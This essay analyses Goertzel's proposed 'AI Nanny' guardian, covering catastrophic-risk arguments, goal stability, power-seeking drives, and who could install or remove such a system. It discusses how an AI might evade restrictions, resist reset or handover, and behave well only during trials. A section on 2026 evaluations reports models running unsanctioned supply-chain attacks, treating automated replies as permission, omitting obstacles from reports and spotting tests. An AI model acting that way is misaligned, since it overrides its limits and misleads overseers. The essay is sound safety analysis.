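Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, but it cannot put a ball back once drawn. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop small groups from doing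 things that almost everyone opposes, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that almost any act will appeal to somebody. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade.

He distinguishes four ways in which a world could be vulnerable.

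| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | A few individuals among many choose to cause it | Nuclear weapons that anybody could make from simple materials |
| Type-2a | Powerful states have strong incentives to cause it | Arsenals that reward whoever strikes first |
| Type-2b | Many actors each do a little harm for their own benefit | A climate far more sensitive to emissions than ours |
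| Type-0 | Nobody intends it, because the danger is hidden | A physics experiment with an unforeseen side effect |

Goertzel's premise 2, with its disaffected young scientists and terrorists, most directly describes a Type-1 world. The events of 2026 suggest that this is too narrow. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not working for terrorists, and their makers did not intend the attack, so that case is closer to Type-0. Companies that race because each fears falling behind are closer to Type-2b. Stopping lone individuals requires better policing, while stopping a race between states or companies requires an authority that can make them all stop at once, and a working Nanny would supply both.

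Bostrom's version is also more cautious than Goertzel's, which moves much more quickly from a dangerous world to a guardian. Bostrom argues only that nobody should be confident that the urn contains no black ball. He does not conclude that the world should leave its semi-anarchic condition by any means available, because the surveillance and global government that would protect it could also make oppression easier and more lasting.

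Goertzel and Pitt supply a good objection to premise 2. Textbooks and the internet contain open knowledge about many very dangerous technologies, but the many existing terrorist groups make little use of it. Goertzel and Pitt think the reasons are sociological, in that the people who join such groups can seldom turn published science into working devices. So knowledge can spread for decades without much effect on the number of attackers. They add that nobody can say how strong this protection is. AI might remove it suddenly, since a capable assistant could supply the skill that these groups lack.

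Critics can also object that Bostrom's urn leaves out defence. The biology that yields a new pathogen can yield a vaccine, and Amodei expects well-made AI systems to be among the best tools against careless or malicious ones. This is a fair reason to doubt that danger must grow with every invention, but it doesn't refute Bostrom, because a single weapon with no timely defence could be catastrophic. Defenders would also have to know which weapon to prepare for.

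Goertzel's own article raises a difficulty for premise 3. When critics said that worldwide surveillance was too hard to build, he replied that the technology was advancing very fast anyway, and he recommended David Brin's *The Transparent Society*, which argues that everyone will soon be able to see what everyone else is doing. If so, people may be able to monitor dangerous technology without a Nanny. Goertzel could answer that even if cameras recorded every laboratory, somebody would still have to recognise the one experiment in a million that is a threat, and then act in time. The premise is sound if human attention is the bottleneck, but weaker if narrow AI can sort through the recordings and leave the decisions to people.

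Early experience with Amodei's evaluators gives the premise some support. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outsiders employee-level access, but thezvi writes that the companies have since withheld some of it, partly to protect their intellectual property. Both companies invited inspection, and monitoring thousands of laboratories that did not would be much harder.

### The cost of delay

Without Premise 5, someone who feared technology could argue for a permanent ban or a permanent Nanny. Goertzel wants the cures, the abundance and eventually the Singularity, so he allows only a temporary constraint. But his term is up to 200 years, which most people would call "very long". He also suggested that if the hard problems remained unsolved when the term ended, humanity could launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. A series of temporary Nannies could amount to much the same thing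 as the permanent constraint he rejects.

One critic objected to Goertzel that researchers might learn to build a Friendly superintelligence after only 20 years, and everybody would then have to wait another 180. Goertzel accepted this and recommended patience, because if the Nanny was working well, nobody would die in the meantime and life would be pleasant. (The mandate he proposed asks for a handover *within* 200 years, so it seems to permit an earlier one.) His reply depends on the Nanny's medical success. About 60 million people die each year, so if the Nanny kept the peace but cured nothing, almost 11 billion would die during those 180 years at today's rate.

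Shorter delays also do harm. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The hosts of *ModelTalk* asked how much an eighteen-month pause would set back cancer cures. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year, so if the pause delayed a complete cure by the full eighteen months, about 15 million people would die in that time. The true figure would be lower, because AI will not cure every cancer at once and a slowdown need not stop medical research.

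These deaths must be weighed against the lives that a delay might save by making extinction less likely. About 8 billion people are alive, so 60 million deaths equal about 0.75% of humanity. Suppose that AGI would end all deaths from disease and age as soon as it arrived, which is the assumption least favourable to waiting. Then a year's delay breaks even for people now alive if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. If safety research is going well, a delay of a year or two could easily lower the risk enough to break even. A 200-year delay without better medicine could not break even for people now alive, because they would all die before it ended.

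The answer changes for someone who also counts future generations. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on a utilitarian view, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, because so many people could live in the future. By that standard Goertzel's 200 years are trivial, and Premise 5 would hardly matter unless the constraint became permanent. So the premise is most convincing to people who care mainly about those alive today, and they also have the strongest reason to object to Goertzel's timetable.

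### Comparing the risks

Someone could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion. A Nanny might be much easier to build than a Friendly superintelligence but still be likely to fail, and a failed Nanny would control the world's robots and surveillance systems. None of the premises sets a limit on that danger. Goertzel recognised this gap when he told critics that the project would be risky and that the question was whether it was better than the alternatives.

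A small calculation shows what the comparison involves. Let *q* be the chance that the Nanny fails disastrously, *s*1 the chance of a good outcome after a successful delay, and *s*0 the chance of a good outcome without a Nanny. If a disastrous failure rules out any good outcome, building a Nanny pays only if

(1 − *q*) · *s*1 > *s*0, which is the same as *q* < 1 − *s*0/*s*1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a good outcome is 0.9 after a delay and 0.6 without one. The Nanny is then worth building only if *q* is below one third. The total chance with the Nanny is 0.675 if *q* is 0.25, but falls to 0.54, below the 0.6 without a delay, if *q* is 0.4. The limit on *q* depends heavily on the chance of a good outcome without a delay, as these cases show, which are also invented and all set *s*1 at 0.9.

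| Chance of a good outcome without a Nanny | Highest acceptable chance of disastrous failure |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 17% |
| 0.85 | 6% |

People who agree about how dangerous an AI Nanny is can therefore disagree about building one. Someone who expects uncontrolled AGI to kill nearly everybody should accept a very risky Nanny, while someone who thinks a decentralized network is likely to turn out well, as Goertzel now does, should accept only one that almost never fails.

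The argument depends heavily on premise 1 because *s*0 has to describe the best alternative, which is not necessarily doing nothing. If a treaty could raise the chance of a good outcome from 0.6 to 0.75, the acceptable risk from a Nanny would fall by half, from a third to a sixth. Delay also lowers the acceptable risk. If the deaths and lost years made a delayed good outcome worth a tenth less than an immediate one, the original limit of 33 percent would drop to about 26 percent.

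The project might also never produce a Nanny. If a failed attempt did no harm, the break-even point would not change, because the world would be back at *s*0. But an attempt might spread knowledge of how to build AGI, or occupy researchers who could have worked on safety. Suppose the project has an even chance of success, *q* is 0.2, and a failed attempt lowers the chance of a good outcome from 0.6 to 0.5. The overall chance is then 0.61, only slightly above the 0.6 chance without an attempt.

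Finally, the formula treats a disastrous Nanny as no worse than any other bad outcome. A machine that kept humanity alive under a cruel and permanent regime could be worse than extinction, and the acceptable *q* would then be smaller. When a critic asked what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw shortly after the Nanny had started work, Goertzel answered only "Oops." He advised getting a feel for the machine before giving it too much power. That would help to the extent that a Nanny behaves the same with little power as with a great deal, but a machine clever enough to run the world might behave well during its trial for its own reasons.

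## Whether a limited guardian is easier to make safe than a superintelligence

Goertzel's fourth premise is that building an AI Nanny is a significantly easier technical problem than building an AI with a predictably high chance of starting a good Singularity. This could be true even if both were too hard for anyone to solve, so he argued separately that a Nanny is feasible. In 2011 he thought humanity could build one in a couple of decades with an effort like the Manhattan Project. He thought it would take many coordinated breakthroughs and a great deal of engineering, but nothing that the science of the time made implausible.

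He divided the work into two steps, building an AGI slightly more intelligent than people and then "nannifying" it, or turning it into a guardian. Anyone who wanted a Friendly superintelligence would also have to build an AGI first, so premise 4 holds only if nannifying an AGI is easier than making one that stays benevolent while it becomes vastly more intelligent.

### Goertzel's case

A superintelligence would probably reach its level by redesigning itself many times. Each version would have to design a more intelligent successor and correctly predict that it would pursue the same goals. If each redesign had a 99 percent chance of preserving the goals, and the errors were independent, the goals would have only about a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 redesigns. Goertzel thought that keeping goals stable raises very thorny philosophical and technical problems, and that solving them would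 expose engineering problems nobody can foresee yet. He also saw an almost irreducible uncertainty in creating something massively more intelligent than oneself.

A Nanny with a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence would avoid the long series of redesigns. It also could not become dramatically more intelligent, a limit Goertzel was willing to accept for 200 years. By comparison, he called the Nanny "merely" a very difficult, very large science and engineering problem.

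Goertzel had his own design, called GOLEM, for keeping an AI's goals stable. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of safety proposals, explains that GOLEM would change itself only when it predicted that the change would serve its original goal better. Goertzel argued that such a system would either keep pursuing that goal or stop acting. GOLEM was at best a theoretical solution to goal stability, and the Nanny let him set that problem aside.

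Goertzel also thought that a design with explicit goals, such as OpenCog, would be easy to make into a guardian, because programmers could write in the goals of an AI Nanny. A critic asked why the machine would not drop those goals and become a dictator. Goertzel replied that "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to change them.

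Goertzel was less confident a few months later. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he and Pitt conceded in 2012 that a dramatically self-improving AGI might be easier to create than a more constrained Nanny. This is consistent with premise 4, which compares the Nanny with a predictably good superintelligence, because a self-improving AGI with no assurance of goodness could be easier to build than either. In that case, a dangerous AGI may well be built before the Nanny that is supposed to prevent it.

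### Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon briefly dismissed the idea in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a chapter in the book *Singularity Hypotheses*. According to the LessWrong entry, they suggested that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a Friendly AI.

Muehlhauser and Goertzel discussed one of those problems in the first part of their 2012 dialogue. Goertzel objected that the chapter gave no reason for its claim that a Nanny would probably need goals that persist under radical self-modification. He still thought that people could build a machine significantly more intelligent than themselves without designing it for radical self-modification. Muehlhauser answered that advanced AIs will want to improve themselves, as humans do, because doing so will help them achieve their final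 goals.

Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that a machine might treat a programmed restriction as one more problem to solve on the way to its goals. Even if it wanted to keep its reluctance to improve quickly, it might get round it by creating a copy of itself without that reluctance. Suppose the Nanny cannot keep up with its surveillance data, so it builds a separate, more intelligent program to analyse them. It has not modified its own intelligence, but it has created the kind of machine that the restriction was meant to rule out. The makers could forbid this too, but they would have to foresee every such route or express the purpose of the restriction so well that the Nanny would reject routes they had not imagined. Sotala and Yampolskiy still think that programmed limits could help to control less sophisticated AGIs.

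The Nanny would also change simply by learning. It would have to learn about two centuries of new technology, and its makers would need to know that its goals would keep their meaning as its understanding of the world changed. This is probably much easier than preserving goals through repeated redesign, but nobody has kept a learning machine's goals stable for close to that long.

### Problems that both machines share

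Even if the Nanny never redesigns itself, its makers must still state its goals correctly. Muehlhauser uses thought experiments from moral philosophy and evidence from psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of a machine that maximizes the satisfaction of people's preferences. Such a machine might alter people's brains so that they want only what is easiest to provide. A Nanny with a mandate to abolish involuntary death could make a similar mistake by persuading people to choose death.

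The inhibition against doing what a strong majority would oppose should stop anything so crude. The Nanny also has an advantage because its goals need to be good enough only for a limited period, whereas a superintelligence might shape the future permanently. The Nanny's makers could leave art, religion and the purpose of life out of the program and let people go on arguing about them, but they could not leave out anything whose neglect would be catastrophic. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that the Nanny would need precisely specified goals to stop other AGIs without harming human interests, and they are unsure how much easier these would be to define than the goals of a freely acting AGI. Overall, they think the proposal "seems to have promise", but that it is unclear whether anyone can make it work.

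The Nanny must then interpret the goals as its makers meant them. Goertzel called this a tough problem with no perfect solution. He relied on the Nanny's mandate to be open-minded about its own mistakes, but admitted that it might misread that mandate as well. Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* is far more optimistic. It dismisses the whole class of scenarios in which an AI programmed to be friendly does something terrible as logically incoherent and extremely implausible. Loosemore has a point, since a machine intelligent enough to run the world would know that a request to make people happy was not a request to drug them. But knowing this would not give the machine a reason to act on it. A tax lawyer may know what a legislature intended and still advise a client to use the literal wording. The makers would have to give the Nanny the goal of following their intentions,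 and state that goal correctly too.

Correcting a mistake once the machine is running may be harder with a Nanny than with most other machines. People can alter an AGI's memory while it remains confined or cooperative, as Sotala and Yampolskiy point out, but a Nanny in operation would not be confined. They also report I.J. Good's warning that a superhuman machine might find ways to stop people from resetting it, including social manipulation. Even if the machine didn't resist, people who had come to depend on it might be unable to reset it, and everybody would depend on the Nanny for peace and perhaps for food and medicine.

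One proposal in the survey would make an AGI indifferent to a particular event, such as the detonation of explosives attached to its hardware, so that humans keep a means of control. Such indifference would be dangerous in a guardian, because a terrorist could destroy the guardian without resistance. The Nanny would have to accept legitimate correction but resist attacks, and anyone who wanted to weaken it could claim to be correcting a mistake.

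The AI Nanny must also recognize dangerous work by others. To do this precisely, it would need a theory of what makes an AGI safe, which Friendly AI researchers lack. It could instead forbid every AI above a certain level of ability, which requires much less understanding but would stop useful safety research. Even a large lead in intelligence is not always enough. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider a network of AGIs that police one another, and warn that even if the network were a hundred times more intelligent than a network of humans, a more sophisticated AGI might overcome it. The Nanny's limited intelligence makes it easier to trust, but also makes it a weaker guardian than a Friendly superintelligence, which would do the same job without a ceiling on its intelligence.

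Muehlhauser and Salamon's claim that building a Nanny would require solving "most, if not all" of the same problems therefore seems closer to the truth than Goertzel's claim that it would be "significantly" easier. The Nanny's makers might avoid radical self-modification and could leave many questions about values open, which would make their work easier. But they would still have to solve the other problems well enough to trust the machine with the world's robots.

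### Omohundro's basic AI drives

Muehlhauser expected self-improvement because of the work of Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who argued that advanced AIs would tend to have certain "basic drives". A drive here is a subgoal that a machine adopts because it helps with its other goals, and it need not involve any feeling or urge. For example, a machine told to cure malaria has a reason to keep itself running, even if its makers never mentioned survival.

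| Drive | Why it helps with almost any goal | How the Nanny's programmed goals affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-protection | A machine that no longer exists cannot achieve anything | They strengthen it, through the mandate to prevent threatening technologies |
| Keeping its goals | A machine with new goals would stop working toward the old ones | They strengthen it, through the inhibition against changing goals |
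| Gaining resources | More computers, energy and robots make most tasks easier | They set no direct limit |
| Self-improvement | A more intelligent machine can make better plans | They oppose it if it is rapid |

Goertzel admired Omohundro's paper but thought its arguments were "mainly evolutionary". If many AIs of roughly equal power compete to survive, those that seek resources will outlast those that don't. The Nanny would have no equals, and one of its goals would be to keep it that way for 200 years. Omohundro's premises would therefore not apply unless somebody got a rival past its defences or it met alien minds. In the dialogue, Goertzel added that the drives Omohundro described might also be absent from a "mindplex", a network of minds that are less separate than human minds.

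His reply rebuts one part of the theory. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, an agent that breaks certain axioms of rational behaviour has weaknesses another agent may exploit. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original drink. They lose money only if somebody offers the trades, so inconsistency is less risky for a machine without rivals.

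But even without competition or natural selection, a machine that is alone has reasons to gather resources and protect itself. A solar storm could destroy the Nanny's satellites, so it has a reason to keep spares. A power cut could shut down its surveillance, so it has a reason to control more power stations. Its work also gives it a reason to keep growing. Suppose 100 dangerous projects begin during its term and it has a 99 percent chance of detecting each. Its chance of catching all of them is only about 37 percent. If more cameras and computers raised the chance of detecting each project to 99.9 percent, its chance of catching them all would rise to about 90 percent.

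The Nanny has potential rivals because humans can build AIs, which is also why it exists. To follow an instruction to remain more powerful than anyone else for 200 years, it must treat people's future inventions as possible competition.

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Muehlhauser replied that he had never thought the drives required competing AIs, and the discussion turned to Nick Bostrom's version of the argument. Bostrom holds that some subgoals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Goertzel accepted that such subgoals exist, but he thought Bostrom's conclusion held only for agents produced by something like natural selection, not for carefully engineered ones. Muehlhauser answered that the ability to plan is enough to lead an agent to these subgoals,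 because an intelligent system works out how to reach its goals. He argued that a superhuman system would notice that it could do better by getting around any hard-wired rule that restricted it.

Goertzel then pointed out that "a wide range" of goals is not "nearly all feasible" goals, so Bostrom's thesis does not settle what a particular machine will do. This is a better reply than the one about competition. Engineers can penalize resource use in the machine's calculations, or choose a goal that a small amount of resources can satisfy completely. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss goals of the second kind, which would leave an AGI with little to gain from seizing more. Guarding the world is a poor candidate for such a goal, because with more resources a Nanny could nearly always make a disaster a little less likely. The drives don't make it inevitable that a Nanny would seek power, but its makers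 would have to design against them, relying on goals they might have stated badly.

### Whether explicit goals would hold

Goertzel's confidence that the Nanny would keep its goals is somewhat at odds with what he told Muehlhauser. He doubted that a superintelligence could devote itself to turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Because pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, he suspected that any highly intelligent system in the real world would be driven partly by processes outside its explicit goals. Such a system might naturally drift away from some goals and toward others.

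He turned this into an "Interdependency Thesis": in practice, a system's intelligence strongly affects which goals it is likely to have. He proposed it as an alternative to Bostrom's Orthogonality Thesis, which holds that a mind's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its ultimate goal can be. Bostrom's example was a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Goertzel expected such a machine to end up with some less idiotic goal, though one commenter on the dialogue replied that many humans already happily devote themselves to pi.

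If Goertzel is right that a system would drift away from its Mickey Mouse goal, the Nanny might also drift away from guarding humanity. He could reply that only stupid goals are unstable, and that protecting people is not stupid. But he admitted that he could not define a stupid goal rigorously, and a mind as far above humans as humans are above apes might see little value in holding back technology for two centuries for humanity's sake. If he is wrong and intelligent machines keep whatever goals they have, the Nanny would be more likely to keep its goals, including any mistakes in them.

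### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nobody has built an AGI with explicit goals on which to test these predictions, but researchers have tested whether today's AI systems stay within their assigned tasks. On 28 September 2026, the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack outside the scope of its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

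The testers also tried clearer instructions that limited the task to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so unclear wording can't have been the only cause. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Requiring the Nanny to consult humans would therefore give little protection if it could treat a vague answer as approval.

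The institute's main caveat was that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. But some models have also crossed limits on the live internet. In an earlier test that UK AISI ran 122 times, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 runs. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers meant to authorize attacks only inside a simulated network, but OpenAI notes that they had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet. The Nanny's makers would have a harder task than these specialists in dangerous AI, because the Nanny's instructions would have to last two centuries instead of a single exercise.

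OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, also had trouble staying within limits. The company held it back in late September because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the company's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Goertzel's advice to get a feel for the Nanny before giving it much power would be less useful with a system that behaved this way.

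Other results are more reassuring. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions, such as unauthorized transactions, in realistic browsing and office settings. In one of OpenAI's simulations, Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases.

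Astra's rate of serious flags is about one in 1,600 tasks, which may be tolerable for an office assistant. At that rate, a Nanny that made a million decisions a day would make more than 600 serious mistakes. The comparison is crude, because a Nanny would face different tasks and its makers would presumably demand a much lower rate. They would also have trouble proving they had achieved it. OpenAI acknowledged in a September revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

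All these systems are trained neural networks, which makes them imperfect evidence about Goertzel's Nanny. Their developers adjust huge numbers of internal values until the model behaves as they want in training, rather than writing a list of goals into the software, so they have to infer from its behaviour what it has learned. When such a model exceeds its assignment, training may have given finishing tasks more weight than respecting limits, or the model may have misinterpreted the limits. If a system had explicit goals, engineers could at least read them and check how much weight each one carried in a decision. Some of the 2026 failures might never occur in that kind of system, or its makers might find them sooner.

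An AI Nanny could still fail as Muehlhauser described, by finding a plan that achieves its main goal while getting around a restriction. It would also probably need neural networks to interpret what its cameras recorded, and an error in that interpretation could make it act wrongly even if its goals were perfectly written. Goertzel warned that designers might understand copies of the human brain too poorly to nannify them, and his warning also fits today's leading models quite well. If a successor to those models is the first machine powerful enough to serve as a Nanny, premise 4 will be much harder to defend than it would be for OpenCog or Hyperon.

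## Who would install an AI Nanny, and whether it would give up power

Even if the AI Nanny works as intended, somebody has to put it in charge of the world, and it has to hand control to a successor within 200 years. When a critic objected that setting up a Nanny would require a world government, Goertzel partly agreed and named two routes he found conceivable. One party could build and install the Nanny without anyone else's permission, or the most powerful governments could cooperate more closely than they did in 2011.

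### Seizure by one party

A lead in AI would not be enough for one country to seize power, because a Nanny has to stop dangerous work in every country. A country that built one alone would have to tap other countries' networks and send robots across their borders. Turchin and colleagues note that if an American AI prevented China from creating an AI, this could be an act of war under international law. A rival that expected such interference might strike first with nuclear weapons. Turchin and colleagues also cite the strategist Herman Kahn's view that merely building a Doomsday bomb, able to kill all of humanity, could provoke other countries more than a nuclear attack would.

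Even announcing a plan to install an AI Nanny might attract foreign and domestic secret services. Anyone who tried would therefore have good reason to work secretly and quickly, both of which are bad for safety.

There may be quieter ways to gain power. Turchin and colleagues mention a scenario by the physicist Max Tegmark in which the first AI makes money and then rigs elections or stages coups. They also suggest that an AI with superhuman negotiating skill could offer its services to every country and unite the world without a war. That would be much better than conquest, but people might not understand what they had agreed to if the AI surpassed them as much as they surpass apes.

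In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt asked how an AI Nanny could come to power "in an ethical way" and left the question open. They were also very sceptical of self-appointed elites who keep AGI to themselves and claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". Outsiders may subvert such a group's leaders or attack it, and a member may defect for money or power. The same reasons for distrust apply to a group that tried to install a Nanny alone, and the temptation would be greatest there because the Nanny would rule the world.

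Seizing power to install the Nanny also fits badly with its inhibition against doing what a strong majority of humans would oppose, since most people might well oppose its installation. The inhibition would take effect only once the Nanny was running, so its makers could still install it against the majority's wishes.

### Agreement among the great powers

In 2011, Goertzel thought the world was clearly moving toward greater unity, "albeit in fits and starts", and that governments would find it easier to cooperate once their leaders saw the risks. Turchin and colleagues think a Nanny may require a united world government, and that one is unlikely to form peacefully under current conditions. They suggest that most countries might give up their sovereignty to the United Nations after a disaster, such as a narrow-AI computer virus that devastated infrastructure.

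The disaster would have to frighten governments without disabling them, and it would have to happen before somebody built a dangerous AGI. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did not persuade the American and Chinese governments to support even a slowdown.

Governments that installed an AI Nanny would have to let it watch their military laboratories and control robots on their territory. They would also have to agree on a list of goals that nobody could easily change. Most arms treaties let countries withdraw. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A Nanny that allowed countries to leave could not do its job, so each government would have to bind its successors for up to two centuries.

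An agreement among the great powers would also leave out most of humanity, since the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have about a quarter of the world's people. Turchin and colleagues suggest that most of the world might integrate peacefully and then bring in any remaining "rogue states" by force. To the people of those states, the agreement would look much like a seizure of power.

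### Trusting the builders

Critics asked Goertzel how anyone could be sure that the builders had not hidden an override, a secret command that would make the Nanny obey only them. He admitted that they might, but thought they would have good reasons not to. If other people suspected an override, some would probably capture and torture the builders to get the password. He also thought that an open, international and democratic process would make a hidden override less likely.

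The threat of torture is a poor safeguard. Because it depends on suspicion, honest builders would face it too, even though they would have no password to give up. Dishonest builders would be in danger only until the Nanny began operating, because they would then command the world's robots.

Openness is a better safeguard, since outsiders could read the code. They would also have to verify that the machine was running that code. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler, which turns readable code into machine instructions, can insert a back door that appears nowhere in the code people read. Inspectors from rival countries could build the software separately and compare the results, and they would have strong reasons to look carefully. But a party that planned to seize power could hardly invite foreign inspectors, so this safeguard would be missing where an override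 is most likely.

Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that publishing the code would let a rival fork the project, that is, copy the code and develop it independently. They imagined one team building a Nanny from OpenCog while another used its own copy to hurry toward a Singularity with a rapidly self-improving AGI. The second team might well finish first, because it would not need surveillance systems, robots or the consent of governments.

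Secrecy would keep the code from that team, but it would also prevent the public from checking for an override. The governments involved could let one another's inspectors read the code under guard without publishing it. That might satisfy the governments, but everyone else would have to trust them. One reader of the 2011 article doubted that even a world government would make the military and intelligence services open and democratic.

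### The comparison with government

Goertzel didn't dispute that the idea was odious. He wrote that he hated bosses, bureaucracies and anything else that restricted his freedom, and that he would not have written the article at 22. At 44, he had accepted that the universe didn't match his ideals. He argued that government is odious too, but that without it gangs of armed thugs would impose something worse. Stone Age people didn't need government because they were few and had few dangerous technologies. Later technologies made government both necessary and possible, and he expected that the technologies that now seemed to make a Nanny necessary would also make it possible. He challenged his critics to name an alternative that was less odious and "still at least moderately realistic".

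The comparison is a good argument for having some authority over dangerous technology, but a weak one for an authority that nobody can remove. Goertzel quoted Winston Churchill's remark that democracy is the worst form of government except for all the others. Churchill said this in 1947, two years after voters had removed him from office. John Locke objected to absolute monarchy on similar grounds in 1689, writing that people who fear polecats and foxes do not make themselves safer by submitting to a lion. Goertzel would have to answer that the AI Nanny would give up power after 200 years.

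### The handover

Goertzel has given two different rules for when the Nanny gives up power. The 2011 article sets the 200-year limit. The 2012 paper with Pitt sets no date and has the Nanny give up control once there is sufficient understanding of AGI design and ethics. A fixed date could force a handover before anyone is ready, but without one the Nanny could stay in power forever if the condition is never met.

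The Nanny is supposed to hand over power to a more intelligent AI, but until then such an AI would be the greatest threat to its control, and the Nanny has a mandate to prevent threatening technologies. The two instructions do not strictly contradict each other. The mandate protects the Nanny's "other goals", which include handing over power, so the Nanny has a reason to permit one successor and prevent all others. But anyone who wanted to build a successor would then need the Nanny's permission.

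The 2011 article does not specify who builds the successor. The Nanny would probably be the best engineer available, and its programmed inhibition covers rapid changes to its own intelligence, not the design of another machine. The 2012 version of the Nanny, however, is not inclined toward "radical self-modification or reproduction", which suggests that people would have to build the successor. The Nanny could help them experiment with very powerful AI by providing a secure laboratory and ending experiments that went wrong, but it would also have orders to stop anything premature and would decide what counted as premature.

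Somebody must also judge whether the successor is ready. The 2011 mandate requires only that it be more intelligent than the Nanny, not that it be benevolent, although a benevolent successor is the purpose of the scheme. Humans would be badly placed to assess a machine more intelligent than the one already ruling them. The 2012 Nanny would make this harder by forcibly preventing radical enhancement of the human brain if that seemed to be leading to a premature Singularity, so people might reach the handover with much the same brains they have now.

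| Who or what decides | How the handover could go wrong |
|---|---|
| A fixed date | The world passes to the best successor available, even if it is dangerous |
| The Nanny | It always finds a reason to wait a little longer |
| A human vote | Voters depend on the Nanny for evidence they cannot check |
| The Nanny and a human vote together | Either can block the handover forever |

A Nanny that honestly tried to protect people might never give up power, because the better it protected them, the weaker the case for replacing it would be. Suppose the best successor has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and another year of testing would reduce this to 0.99 percent. With 8 billion people alive, the extra year would save 800,000 lives on average. In today's world, about 60 million people would die while a machine that could end all death was delayed for a year, so the extra testing would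 not be worthwhile. Under a Nanny that had already abolished disease and involuntary death, almost no one would die during the delay, so the testing would be justified. The same reasoning would apply every following year, for as long as testing reduced the risk at all.

The 200-year limit should stop this reasoning, but it is only one of several unranked goals, so the Nanny might stay in power longer without malfunctioning. If it thought the only available successor would kill people, its mandate to help abolish involuntary death and its inhibition against doing what most people oppose would both count against handing over power.

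Goertzel thought a relaunched Nanny might have a more sophisticated condition for giving up control. But to relaunch it, people would have to stop a machine that resists changes to its goals, edit those goals and restart it. If they could do that in year 200, they could probably do it in year 50. Whoever had that ability would really rule the world, and everyone would have the same reasons to worry about them as about builders with a secret override.

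Limits on emergency power have usually depended on someone who could enforce them. For about three centuries, Roman dictators served no more than six months, and the Senate, other magistrates and armed citizens could have resisted them. Sulla and Caesar, who had armies of their own, took the office without that limit. Sulla later chose to resign, and Goertzel expects roughly the same of an AI Nanny because it would have no lust for power. He may be right about its motives, but nobody could force it to give up power if it calculated that staying was better.

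### Permanent control

If the handover fails, the Nanny's rule could last indefinitely. The economist Bryan Caplan observed in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that the totalitarian states of the twentieth century had two great weaknesses. Their leaders died, and the successors of Stalin and Mao relaxed the system. These states also had freer and richer neighbours, whose example undermined their people's belief in the regime. A world government would have no neighbours, and new technology could keep leaders alive longer and expose dissenters earlier.

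Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate dropped to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and rose to 25 percent if that number fell to one. These are guesses, but the difference between the last two is so large that anyone who roughly shares his view should be very reluctant to unify the world, even to prevent a different catastrophe.

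A Nanny would remove both weaknesses Caplan identified, since it would not die and would have no foreign rivals. Its robots would be more obedient than the Soviet troops who refused to storm the Russian parliament in August 1991. But a Nanny that worked as designed would have no ideology to impose and no enemies to purge, so "totalitarian" is the wrong word for it. The danger is that somebody might capture it, or that a mistake in its goals might last as long as the Nanny does.

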